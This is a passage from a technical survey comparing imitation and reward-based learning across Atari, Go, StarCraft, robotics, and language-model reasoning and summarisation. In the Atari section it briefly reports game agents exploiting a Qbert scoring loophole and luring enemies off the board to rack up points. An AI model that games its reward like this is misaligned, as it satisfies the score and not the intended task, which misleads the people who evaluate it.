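| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
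| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Qbert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | – | – | 188 | 973 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | – | – | 1,168 | 2,072 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in eight of nine tasks. Both pass the stricter form of the second of the four yardsticks. D-REX used no task reward, not even to rank the demonstrations, so its result is direct evidence that a reward inferred from demonstrations can take an agent past the best of them.

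However, the demonstrators were only partly trained agents, chosen to leave room for improvement. The published scores are also the best of three training runs, and identifying the best run requires the true score. Qbert, the most striking result, is poor evidence that either method inferred the demonstrator's intentions. The T-REX agent learned to repeatedly lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no recording showed, although its learned reward predicted the true scores poorly. The D-REX agent exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points.

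T-REX scored zero in Hero, although its best recording had over 13,000 points. In Pong, it learned to prefer long, close games. D-REX scored lower in Pong than its average recording, and lower than an agent rewarded only for each moment the game continued. D-REX beat that agent in every other game, so it had usually learned more than how to keep the game going.

GAIL mostly did badly on the same recordings, but in Hopper it scored 2,700, more than twice the score of the best recording. This is consistent with Ho and Ermon's proof, which covers only an agent that matches the expert perfectly. An agent that matches the expert imperfectly can score higher than the expert. In Hopper the attempt ends when the robot falls, so GAIL's bias towards long attempts may have helped.

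Only one of these experiments used human demonstrations. In it, Brown and colleagues trained T-REX on recordings of novices playing five Atari games, ranked by their true scores. T-REX clearly beat the best novice recording in Qbert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but not in Montezuma's Revenge or Ms Pacman.

### Later methods that claim to go beyond the expert

Papers claiming "beyond-expert" performance differ in where the extra information comes from. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) train an agent without showing it the task reward. They add two bonuses to a GAIL-style imitation reward. The first is a curiosity bonus, which is larger when a model trained on the demonstrations wrongly predicts what will happen next. The second rewards the agent for reaching situations unlike those it has recently seen.

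The expert was an agent trained on the game's real score, and the learner saw only a tenth of what it did before losing its first life. Zhao and colleagues compared several combinations of rewards on six Atari games:

| Rewards used | Average score as a multiple of the expert's | Games in which the agent beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.37 | 1 |
| Imitation and new situations | 0.64 | 2 |
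| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 |
| Curiosity and new situations | 4.71 | 5 |
| All three | 5.33 | 6 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from curiosity. In many games, a player who keeps seeing new things also stays alive and scores points, so curiosity is a decent substitute for the score. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on this. The demonstrations still help, because the curiosity model learns from them, but the result is better evidence about Atari than about imitation. The sixth win, in StarGunner, is also uncertain, because the agent averaged 25,361 against the expert's 22,495 with a standard deviation of more than 38,000 across ten runs.

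A person's equipment can limit her demonstrations as much as her skill does. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2026) consider people who control a robot arm with a joystick that moves it in only two dimensions at a time. They use these demonstrations to infer a reward for progress through the task, and they estimate the reward of unfamiliar situations by interpolating in time. The reward depends on where the arm is and not on how it got there, so the arm can take shortcuts that the joystick doesn't allow. A real arm finished its task in 11 seconds, ten times faster than one trained to copy the demonstrations. The method infers the reward without a task score, but Li, Jain and colleagues assume that a good demonstration moves steadily towards the goal. The robot outperformed what people could do with the joystick, but they could do much better with their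 hands than with the joystick.

In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), the agent receives the task reward throughout. It also sees recordings of the situations an expert went through, but not the expert's actions, so it guesses each action by finding a similar change in its own experience. It then compares the long-run reward it expects from the expert's action and from its own, and gives the expert less influence when its own looks better. The agent surpassed mediocre experts and earned up to 130% more reward than a standard reinforcement learner without demonstrations. This is good evidence that demonstrations speed up learning from reward, but it can't show that imitation alone can surpass the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis argue that going beyond the expert requires some additional signal. In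 D-REX that signal is the assumption about noise, and in the study by Zhao and colleagues it is the bonus for novelty.

### Rewarding reasoning that leads to a stored answer

Language models also make it possible to infer rewards from the many datasets that contain questions and human answers but no record of how people reached those answers. The model writes its own reasoning, the program adds the stored answer after it, and the probability the model gives to that answer is the reference-answer reward. In the last section, the reward was instead the expert's probability for the learner's action.

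If x is the question, z the reasoning and y the stored answer, the main versions are:

- **Probability:** π(y|x, z), which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use in their method VeriFree.
- **Average probability:** the mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use.
- **Log-probability:** log π(y|x, z), the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities.

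Yu and colleagues explain why they prefer the average with an example of two pieces of reasoning that differ in the probability they give to one token of a three-token answer:

| Token probabilities | Probability | Average probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.54 | −5.1 |
| 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.032 | 0.55 | −3.5 |

The first reward differs by a factor of five, while the second barely changes. Yu and colleagues argue that such a difference is often trivial, for instance when the model was about to use a synonym. They also subtract the score the answer gets without reasoning, so the model gets no reward for an answer it could have guessed immediately.

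When exactly one string is correct, the probability version equals the average of a task reward. Suppose some reasoning gives the right answer a probability of 0.3. If the model samples an answer and a verifier marks it, the reward is 1 on 30% of attempts and 0 on the rest, averaging 0.3. VeriFree gives 0.3 every time, so the average is the same but there is less noise. Like any task reward, it lets the model solve problems that the person could not, provided the stored answer is right, for instance because it came from an experiment.

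These rewards do about as well as verifiers in practice. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on general questions and got 46.9% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 47.0% with another language model as the verifier. Yu and colleagues averaged seven tests for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.9 |
| VeriFree, as reproduced by Yu and colleagues | 49.4 |
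| Verifier model | 52.0 |
| Rule-based verifier | 52.6 |
| Average probability | 53.6 |

A one-point lead is small, but the average-probability reward needs no verifier, so training can include questions whose answers are hard to check by rule.

### An imitation term and a reinforcement term

The model that receives a reference-answer reward also computes it, so a training step can raise the reward in two ways. It can make good reasoning more likely, or it can make the stored answer more likely after the same reasoning. For the log-probability version, the gradient is the average over the model's reasoning of

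log π(y|x, z) × ∇ log π(z|x) + ∇ log π(y|x, z)

The first term is the policy gradient, with the log-probability as the reward for the reasoning. The second is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the stored answer, with the model's reasoning added to the prompt. So this method combines imitation and reinforcement. In practice, developers also subtract a baseline from the reward in the first term.

VeriFree's gradient has the same two parts, but it multiplies both by π(y|x, z). Zhou and colleagues illustrate the difference with reasoning that concludes there are 7 apples when the stored answer is 6. The log-probability version still trains the model with full weight to write 6 after that reasoning, which Zhou and colleagues suspect teaches the model to ignore its reasoning. VeriFree gives the example almost no weight because the model assigns 6 a very low probability.

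The choice between log-probability and probability also affects how a model deals with uncertainty. Suppose that for some type of question, the best available reasoning leaves a 60% chance that the reference answer is A and a 40% chance that it is B. A model maximises the average log-probability by giving A a probability of 0.6, and the average probability by giving A a probability of 1. If the models sample their answers, the first is right 52% of the time and the second 60%. If both give their most likely answer, both are right 60% of the time. As with the expert's log-probability, the log-probability objective favours copying the spread of answers, while the probability objective favours picking the most common one.

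*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduced a refinement, JEPO, that scores a group of attempts together by the logarithm of their average probability. If one piece of reasoning gives the stored answer a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.005, the average of the two logarithms is −3.0, but the logarithm of the average is −1.4. The second figure is closer to the true log-probability that the model reaches the answer, because the model reaches it fairly often even when only one of the two lines of reasoning is good. JEPO treats the reasoning as a hidden step between question and answer, and its aim is still to make the stored human answer as likely as possible.

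### Meta's comparison on short answers and long proofs

In February 2026 Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, a study from Meta, compared all these rewards under the same conditions. On MATH, a set of competition problems with short answers, they trained Llama 3.2 3B on about 7,000 problems. Perplexity measures how surprising the model finds the stored answers, and a value of 1 would mean that it was certain of every token:

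| Training | Correct, most likely answer | Correct, sampled answer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 10.8% | 67.3 |
| SFT without reasoning | 14.4% | 10.0% | 2.6 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 42.7% | 41.4% | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2% | 41.4% | 7.1 |
| Average probability | 44.0% | 38.4% | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3% | 34.7% | 2.2 |

All the reward-trained models score within two points of each other when judged by their most likely answers. The log-probability model does clearly worse when its answers are sampled, as the example of A and B suggests, but it has the best perplexity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the same pattern with a Qwen model and a second set of problems. In three of the four combinations, the log-probability reward did slightly better than the right-or-wrong reward on most likely answers.

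The log-probability reward's 29-point lead over SFT doesn't show that reward beats imitation in general, because the SFT model never saw a worked solution. It had to write the final answer straight after the question, which few people could do for competition problems. Some of the other models' improvement may also come from learning the expected format, since an answer counts only if it equals the stored one. The results support a narrower conclusion, that a reward can teach a model to reason towards human answers when nobody has recorded human reasoning. A comparison with SFT on full human solutions would test imitation better.

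The results on long answers are much less encouraging. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same model on about 50,000 mathematical proofs:

| Training | Perplexity of the stored proofs | Length of the reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 |
| Average probability | 3.05 | 9 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 |
| SFT without reasoning | 3.04 | none |

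The probability version learned nothing because the chance of reproducing a whole proof word for word is negligible. At the starting model's average probability of roughly 0.28 per token, a 300-token proof has a probability below 1 in 10^160. The log-probability version learned only as much as SFT. Its reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including formatting, which left almost no reasoning to reinforce and turned the method into SFT.

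Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that part of the cause was present before training. Longer reasoning tended to go with a lower probability for the stored answer, so the reinforcement term favoured shorter reasoning from the start. The reasoning also became shorter at first on MATH, but it recovered there and not on proofs. Penalising short reasoning or holding the model closer to its starting point preserved the reasoning but lowered the scores. First training the model to write proofs after its own reasoning kept the reasoning at a stable length, but the final result again only matched SFT.

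They suggest that a model writing a long answer may be able to reason inside the network as it writes, so that separate reasoning adds little. Training time may matter too. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* reports that JEPO overtook SFT on long answers after about ten times as much training.

### Better answers that look worse

Even if the reasoning had survived, this way of scoring proofs could not have shown that the model had become better at mathematics than the people it learned from. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured only the probability the model assigned to the human proofs, and did not check whether the proofs it wrote itself were correct.

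The same problem affects training. Suppose the stored human proof has 100 tokens, and a model produces two lines of reasoning about the problem. One leads towards the human proof and gives each of its tokens a probability of 0.5, for a log-probability reward of −69. The other leads to a correct proof half as long, which makes the human proof less likely. The human proof's tokens then have an average probability of perhaps 0.3, and the reward is about −120. Training will favour the first line of reasoning and discourage the shorter proof, because the program does not evaluate the proof the model would have written.

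When an answer is short and has only one correct form, matching the human answer is the same as being correct, so the reward doesn't limit how well the model can reason. Longer answers can be correct in more ways, so a correct answer may differ from the human one. The highest possible score then goes to a model that predicts the human text perfectly. If a reference proof contains a mistake, the model gets the most reward for reasoning that makes that mistake likely.

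## Copying and reward compared in games and robots

Board games avoid the problem with long proofs, because the rules decide who has won whether or not a program's moves resemble anyone else's. They also offer the clearest comparisons between copying and reward. In the best-known ones, DeepMind researchers trained networks of the same design by each method.

### AlphaGo with and without search

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network to predict the moves in 160,000 games played by strong amateurs (6 to 9 dan) on KGS, an online Go server. On positions it had not seen, the network's top choice matched the human move 57% of the time. The team then trained a copy of the network by having it play earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After one day and 1.28 million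 games, the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

Neither network looked ahead, so search did not contribute to this result. The result may still overstate the benefit of training with reward. The reward-trained network sampled its moves from its output probabilities. If the network trained on human moves did the same, it sometimes played the poor moves that its demonstrators sometimes played. A lower sampling temperature would then have removed many of those moves without any reward.

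The program that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil also used search. It explored possible continuations, concentrating on moves that a network suggested, and evaluated the positions it reached in two ways. In a playout, a fast and crude policy, also trained on human moves, finished the game and the rules decided who had won. A second network, the value network, estimated the winner directly. It had learned to do this from 30 million games that the reward-trained network played against itself. Silver and colleagues rated versions with different parts on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games:

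| Player | Source of the training signal | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Human-move network, no search | Human moves | 1,517 |
| The same network with search and playouts | Human moves | 2,416 |
| The same, with the value network added | Human moves and self-play results | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | – | 2,908 |

Search added about 900 points to networks that had learned only from human moves, and the value network added another 474. Imitation can therefore support much stronger play when a program can try out moves and score the results. Search goes beyond copying because every playout ends in a win or a loss, but here that reward guides the choice of move and doesn't train any network.

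The finished program used the human-move network, not the reward-trained one, to suggest moves. Silver and colleagues found that the human-move network worked better inside the search, presumably because people consider a wider range of promising moves. Learning from reward improved the finished program only through the value network.

### A copy that predicts people better and plays worse

AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that played at random and repeated this loop:

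1. In each position, run a search of 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the current network, and play a move that the search favours.
2. At the end of the game, record the winner.
3. Train the network to predict both the search's choice of moves and the winner.

Half of the third step is behavioural cloning, with the network's own search as the expert. The search usually chooses much stronger moves than the network would alone. It also improves as the network improves, so the network still has a better player to copy. The rules of Go and the final score make the search stronger than the network, so the task reward still determines the direction of improvement.

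For comparison, the team trained a network of identical design on the KGS games:

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of professionals' moves | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting who won professional games | 0.207 | 0.177 |

A lower error is better, and calling every game even would score 0.25. The self-play network was worse at predicting a professional's next move but better at predicting the winner. It also played better, overtaking the human-trained player within 24 hours of training. This is direct evidence that a network can score better on the cloning objective while scoring worse on the task reward.

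Both players used search during games, so the difference between them came from training. But the self-play network also learned from search during training, so the experiment does not show how far reward alone would have taken it. The network trained on human games did more than imitate, since it learned to predict the winners as well as the moves.

A larger version trained for 40 days reached 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 without. Even without search, it was rated above Fan Hui and about 1,500 points above the 2016 network trained on human moves. Some of that gap comes from a larger, better-designed network, but none comes from looking ahead during the game.

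AlphaGo Zero surpasses the best human alive, the hardest of the four yardsticks. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences from professional play and eventually chose previously unknown variations over them, so it did more than recombine its predecessors' moves.

AlphaGo Zero's success is limited evidence that human data does harm. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, and it beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master by 89 games to 11, which fits Sutton's view that human knowledge eventually limits progress. But Master also relied on hand-designed features, which may have held it back instead of the human games.

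### AlphaStar needed its demonstrators

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army in real time, without seeing most of what their opponent is doing. DeepMind's 2019 agent, AlphaStar, used no search during play, so it is a better test of what training on reward adds.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained agents to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, rated at least 3,500. They then fine-tuned the agents on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. These agents, one for each of the game's three races, had an average rating of 3,699 against people online. After 44 days of reinforcement learning, their average rating was about 6,050, above 99.8% of ranked players.

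Most of the gain of about 2,350 points only made up for poor imitation. The cloned agents ranked above 84% of players, so roughly three-quarters of the people good enough to be in the data were better. Unlike the chess models trained on weaker players, the agents showed no sign of benefiting from averaging over many people. Reward then brought them up to about the level of the elite demonstrators, which put AlphaStar above its average demonstrator but below its best. Only the agent for the Protoss race, at 6,275, finished above the 6,200 cutoff, and the top professionals of the time were above 7,000.

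Vinyals and colleagues also tested how much the agent needed human data, on one map with a shorter training run. The ratings are on a separate scale, where an opponent that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "very easy" opponent scores 418:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reward, no human data | 149 |
| Copying only | 936 |
| Reward, starting from the copy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty for leaving the copy | 1,400 |
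| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

Agents trained on reward without demonstrations did far worse than agents that copied people. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it has to build and control them correctly over thousands of steps before it benefits from them. Random exploration almost never achieves this. Even when an agent started as a copy of human play, reward added only 84 points until the developers also kept the agent close to human play. The rewards in the last row are imitation rewards, since they measure how closely the agent follows the order in which a person constructed buildings and units. The best agent in this test learned from both kinds of reward at once.

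The choice of opponents mattered too. An agent that only plays itself can keep learning to beat one strategy while forgetting how to beat another. When the team added opponents trained specifically to find the main agents' weaknesses, the rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693. Adding others trained to find weaknesses in the whole pool of agents raised it to 1,824. The task reward was still winning, so this part of the gain came from the design of the self-play.

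### Strategy games without demonstrations

Later agents learned to play games with hidden information without human data. In the board game Stratego, for example, players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces. Earlier attempts cost millions of dollars and did not reach the level of the best human players. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, passed that level for a few thousand dollars, and they describe their agent's level as "vastly superhuman". The agent also searched during play, so the result does not show how much reward alone contributed.

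Generals.io comes closer to doing so. In this simpler relative of StarCraft, two players expand across a partly hidden grid and try to capture each other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that started with random play and learned only from wins and losses. After seven days of training on four graphics processors (GPUs), it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

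An earlier agent from the same group began by cloning expert games and reached only the top 25 on the public ladder. This does not prove that cloning hurt it, because the new game simulator runs thousands of times faster and the training method changed in other ways.

The new agent faced the problem that Patel raised with Sutton, which is how to reach a first success. In a full-sized game, the generals start at least 17 steps apart, and a random player hardly ever captures one. Straka and colleagues began with the generals two to six steps apart and moved them further apart in five stages, each ending once the agent won 60% of its games against a random opponent. These easier games gave the agent the head start that human recordings had given AlphaStar, and developers can use this method when they can change the task at will.

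### Robots that practise after copying

Most robot policies learn mainly by imitation. The largest are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Practice with a reward signal can improve them a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a pretrained policy's average success rate rose from 42% to 97% (29 of 30 attempts) after at most ten minutes of data from the robot's own practice. Nobody had to step in during training.

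A second study from 2026, *Achieve What You Imagined*, adapted a policy to four real tasks with 40 to 200 demonstrations each. Supervised fine-tuning brought it to 43.4%, and reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, raised this to 75.1%. But π0.5, the pretrained policy that Scherer and colleagues also used, reached 61.4% on the same tasks. A stronger model therefore achieved more than half of the gain over fine-tuning without this reinforcement learning.

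Neither success rate shows that a robot has outperformed its demonstrators. A skilled person controlling the same arm may succeed nearly every time, and a robot that fails once in 30 attempts would then still be less reliable. Robots may have more room to exceed people in speed. The arm that learned from joystick demonstrations was faster than its demonstrators, but the joystick had slowed them down.

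Information about failures can also help. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) compares DAgger, which learns only from good actions, with a method that also pushes the policy away from actions that led to failure. The second method did better on all four two-armed tasks, which included inserting a USB plug with sub-millimetre precision. The paper contrasts this method with Physical Intelligence's π\*0.6, which receives a label marking each action as "improved" or "unimproved", and argues that a large network can partly ignore a single label. The failure-based method and π\*0.6 both use information about which of the robot's own actions worked, which ordinary demonstrations lack.

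Reinforcement learning does not always outperform imitation when practice time is short. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023) trained a real robot to hang up a piece of cloth, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. After two hours of practice, earlier reinforcement learning methods had not overtaken a policy cloned from demonstrations. The team's own method keeps the cloned policy and trains a second one alongside it. At each step both propose an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher estimated future reward. This is similar to following whichever demonstrator would do best from the current state, except that one of the candidates is the policy being trained. The team's method did 2.4 times as well as the best earlier method.

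Hu and colleagues also found that a deep image network worked well for cloning but poorly for reinforcement learning, while the reverse was true of a shallower one. Using the same network to compare copying with reward can therefore favour one of them.

### Copying can win on fixed data

The robots above improved by practising. Offline reinforcement learning instead tries to learn a better policy from a fixed set of recordings labelled with rewards, without any new attempts. It is the closest match to cloning because both methods learn from the same data.

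Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, made this comparison in a study known as robomimic. The table gives success rates on simulated tasks for cloning with a network that remembers earlier observations, and for BCQ, the better of two standard offline methods:

| Who produced the recordings | Task | Cloning with memory | Offline reinforcement learning |
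|---|---|---|---|
| A learning agent, at all stages of training | Lift a cube | 70.7% | 91.3% |
| A learning agent, at all stages of training | Move a can | 68.7% | 75.3% |
| One skilled person | Fit a nut onto a rod | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| One skilled person | Pass a hammer between two arms | 71.3% | 7.3% |
| Six people of mixed skill | Move a can | 100% | 62.7% |
| Six people of mixed skill | Pass a hammer between two arms | 65.3% | 2.6% |
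| The two least skilled people | Move a can | 92.0% | 29.3% |

Reward helped with the machine's recordings, which mix good attempts with bad ones. The clone copied both, while the offline learner could use the rewards to tell them apart. On human recordings, cloning did much better than offline learning, even when the people were inexperienced.

One possible reason is that a success reward barely distinguishes between recordings when nearly all of them end in success. That cannot be the whole reason, because cloning still led by 70.0% to 44.7% on a set that Mandlekar and colleagues built with one successful and one failed human attempt from each starting position. Offline learning also has to estimate the value of actions that nobody took, without being able to test those estimates. Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem suggests the same weakness, since it applies to learners that know every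 recorded reward but cannot practise.

Practice alone was not enough either. The reinforcement learning algorithm that produced the machine-generated recordings could practise freely in the simulator, but even after a lot of tuning it solved only the two easiest of the five simulated tasks, all of which people could demonstrate.

These results also show how much comparison with a weak cloned policy can exaggerate the benefit of reward. On the hammer task with one skilled demonstrator, giving the cloned policy a memory raised its success rate from 17.3% to 71.3%, a larger gain than reinforcement learning produced in *Achieve What You Imagined*. The cloned policies did benefit from task scores, though, because the team tested every method's policy repeatedly during training and reported its best success rate. Such testing would take a long time on a real robot, and the loss on the recordings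 is an unreliable guide to which version works best.

### The comparisons side by side

The rows use different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Where nobody demonstrated, the agent learned from self-play alone.

| Task | Who demonstrated | After copying | After reward | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 2016, no search | Strong amateurs | Won under 20% against the reward-trained network | Won over 80% against the copy | – |
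| Go, 2016, with search | Strong amateurs | 2,416 Elo | 2,890 Elo | Fan Hui, European champion: 2,908 |
| Go, 2017, with search | Strong amateurs, for the copy only | Overtaken within 24 hours of training | 5,185 Elo, larger network | Top professionals lost 60–0 to a program rated 4,858 |
| StarCraft II | Top 22% of players, then an elite group | 3,699 | About 6,050 | Above 7,000 |
| Stratego | Nobody | – | "Vastly superhuman", by its developers' description | – |
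| Generals.io | Nobody | – | 189–67 and 32–18 | The two losing players |
| Real robots, ten minutes of practice | Pretraining data | 42% | 97% | – |
| Real robots, world-model feedback | People, 40–200 demonstrations per task | 43.4% | 75.1% | – |
| Simulated can, fixed data | Six people | 100% | 62.7% | – |

Agents have clearly beaten the best people only in games, and the StarCraft agent did not reach that level. The robot results mostly measure how much a policy has improved from its starting point.

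### What made the games favourable

AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could work out the position after any sequence of moves and search ahead without playing those moves in a real game. Nobody can write equally exact rules for how a wet towel folds over a rail.

Scoring in Go was also correct and took no human effort once the rules had been adjusted. Human scoring rules can be ambiguous if a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory, so Silver and colleagues trained the program with a scoring rule that a computer can always apply, and used the normal Chinese rules for matches. Dota 2 needed more work. According to Straka and colleagues, OpenAI's agent for that game learned from frequent rewards that its developers had designed by hand. A robot's developers may have to build a detector for success or watch every attempt.

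Agents can also make far more attempts in games than robots can in the physical world. The larger AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in 40 days. A robot making one attempt a minute, day and night, would need 55 years to match that. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs up to 42.8 million turns per second on one GPU when the moves are random. People play two turns per second, so at top speed each second of simulation covers about eight months of continuous human play.

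Robotics researchers are trying to create similar conditions. *World-Gymnast* (2026) describes the cost of physical interaction as the basic bottleneck. It lets a robot policy practise inside a video model that predicts what its actions will do, and a vision-language model rewards the attempts. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, is confident that a more traditional approach will win. In that approach, developers rebuild real scenes in an ordinary simulator, train the policy there and move it to the robot. He sees getting reinforcement learning to work as the field's main remaining problem, because people cannot keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task.

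Either route could give robots millions of attempts. But a simulated towel only resembles a real one, while a simulated game of Go is identical to the real game. A policy that learns to rely on the differences between the simulated and real towels will score well in simulation but fail with a real towel.

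## Whether the evaluator sets the next ceiling

Unlike Go, tasks such as summarisation have no rules that determine success, so developers have to base the reward on a person's or a model's judgement. Silver and Sutton expect such rewards to impose their own ceiling, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. That ceiling may still be well above the one on imitation, since many people who could not write a good joke can recognise one.

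### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

An early test came from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, began with about 123,000 Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters themselves had written. They fine-tuned language models to predict those summaries, then went further in three steps:

1. Show paid labellers two summaries of the same post and ask which is better.
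2. Train a reward model, a network that gives each summary a score, to predict their choices. (The loss is the one T-REX uses for ranked demonstrations.)
3. Improve the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning on that score, minus a KL penalty for moving away from where it started.

Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters was still preferred about 65% of the time after correcting for the greater length of its summaries. All the models generated text at a temperature of zero, so the imitation models already had whatever benefit a majority vote could give them.

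Reddit users wrote the human summaries casually, so this result shows that the model beat the average demonstration but gives little evidence of how it compares with the best writers. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations, and a model trained to imitate those might have done much better.

The team also tested two imitation rewards. One was ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human reference. When the team selected summaries by ROUGE, quality peaked sooner and much lower than when they selected by the reward model. The other was a summary's log-probability under the copying model. On pairs of summaries from the feedback-trained models, it matched the labellers' choices no more than half the time, compared with 62% for the reward model, so resemblance to human summaries was no longer a guide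 to quality.

OpenAI later used the same method for ChatGPT. But human judgement can also improve a model without reinforcement learning. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), people wrote comments on 100 summaries, a model revised the summaries accordingly, and researchers fine-tuned a model on the best revisions. Its summaries matched human-written ones, winning 51% of comparisons, while those from a model fine-tuned on the unrevised summaries won only 44%.

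### Why go through a reward model?

Everything in a reward model comes from the labellers' choices, so it is puzzling that training one helps. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) cites the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which states that processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. The new summaries that the policy writes during training add no information about human taste either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person. Skipping the reward model and fitting the policy directly to the labellers' choices should therefore work at least as well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

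Suppose labellers prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. The standard reward model assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

so the best fit makes A's reward higher by log 4, or 1.39. As in maximum-entropy IRL, a policy trained on that reward with an entropy bonus then chooses A 80% of the time. The direct route puts the policy's log-probabilities in place of r_A and r_B. The best fit is again a difference of 1.39, and the policy again chooses A 80% of the time.

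Swamy and colleagues prove that this holds generally under certain conditions. Maximising the reward log π with an entropy bonus recovers the policy π, as it did when π was the expert's. So if the available reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies, maximising the best-fitting reward in this way recovers the best-fitting policy. The proof assumes perfect optimisation. A second version covers training with a KL penalty towards a starting model, provided the network can represent the best policies.

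In practice, though, training a reward model first helps. Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries with Pythia, a family of open models. They trained the policy and the reward model from the same starting point on the same comparisons. For the two-stage method, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the policy on those pairs. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method beat direct DPO by 10 to 12 points, whether it had all of the human data or only a fraction. It also improved a policy already trained with direct DPO, without any new human data.

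### Checking can be easier to learn than doing

Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that judging behavior can be simpler to learn than producing it. In a maze, a good run reaches the exit without passing through a wall, and a reward model can learn that rule from a modest number of comparisons. A policy must specify which way to turn at every square, but reinforcement learning can compute those turns from the learned rule without more human data. In effect, the two-stage method searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward, while direct fitting has to search all policies.

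They also tested other explanations:

- **More practice examples make training easier.** Nearly tripling the number of posts on which the policy practised barely changed the result.
- **Reward models benefit from more varied data.** The second stage still helped when all the comparisons came from a single model's summaries.
- **Reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.** They did, but they were also better at predicting human choices on familiar ones, which a simpler learning task would explain.

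In support of their explanation, they found that a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy. They also predicted that the second stage's advantage would disappear where checking a summary is no easier than writing one. The second stage added about one point when summaries were only two words long, and nothing when ROUGE was the measure of quality. With ROUGE, a checker has to memorise the reference summaries, and a model that has memorised them can write them out.

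Both predictions held, although two-word summaries may leave little room for one method to outperform another. Swamy and colleagues claim only to have found less evidence against this explanation than against the others. The explanation also predicts that the advantage would disappear with unlimited comparisons, so a reward model would make better use of limited human judgement without going beyond what that judgement favours. Since both methods learned from comparisons, the experiment does not test learning from reward against copying demonstrations.

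### Models that grade themselves

A developer can let a model grade its own answers without outside judgement. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) analyse the simplest such grade, the log-probability that the model gives to a whole answer. This is the expert log-probability reward, with the model itself used as the expert. Maximising this reward, which they call sharpening, leads to the model's single most likely answer.

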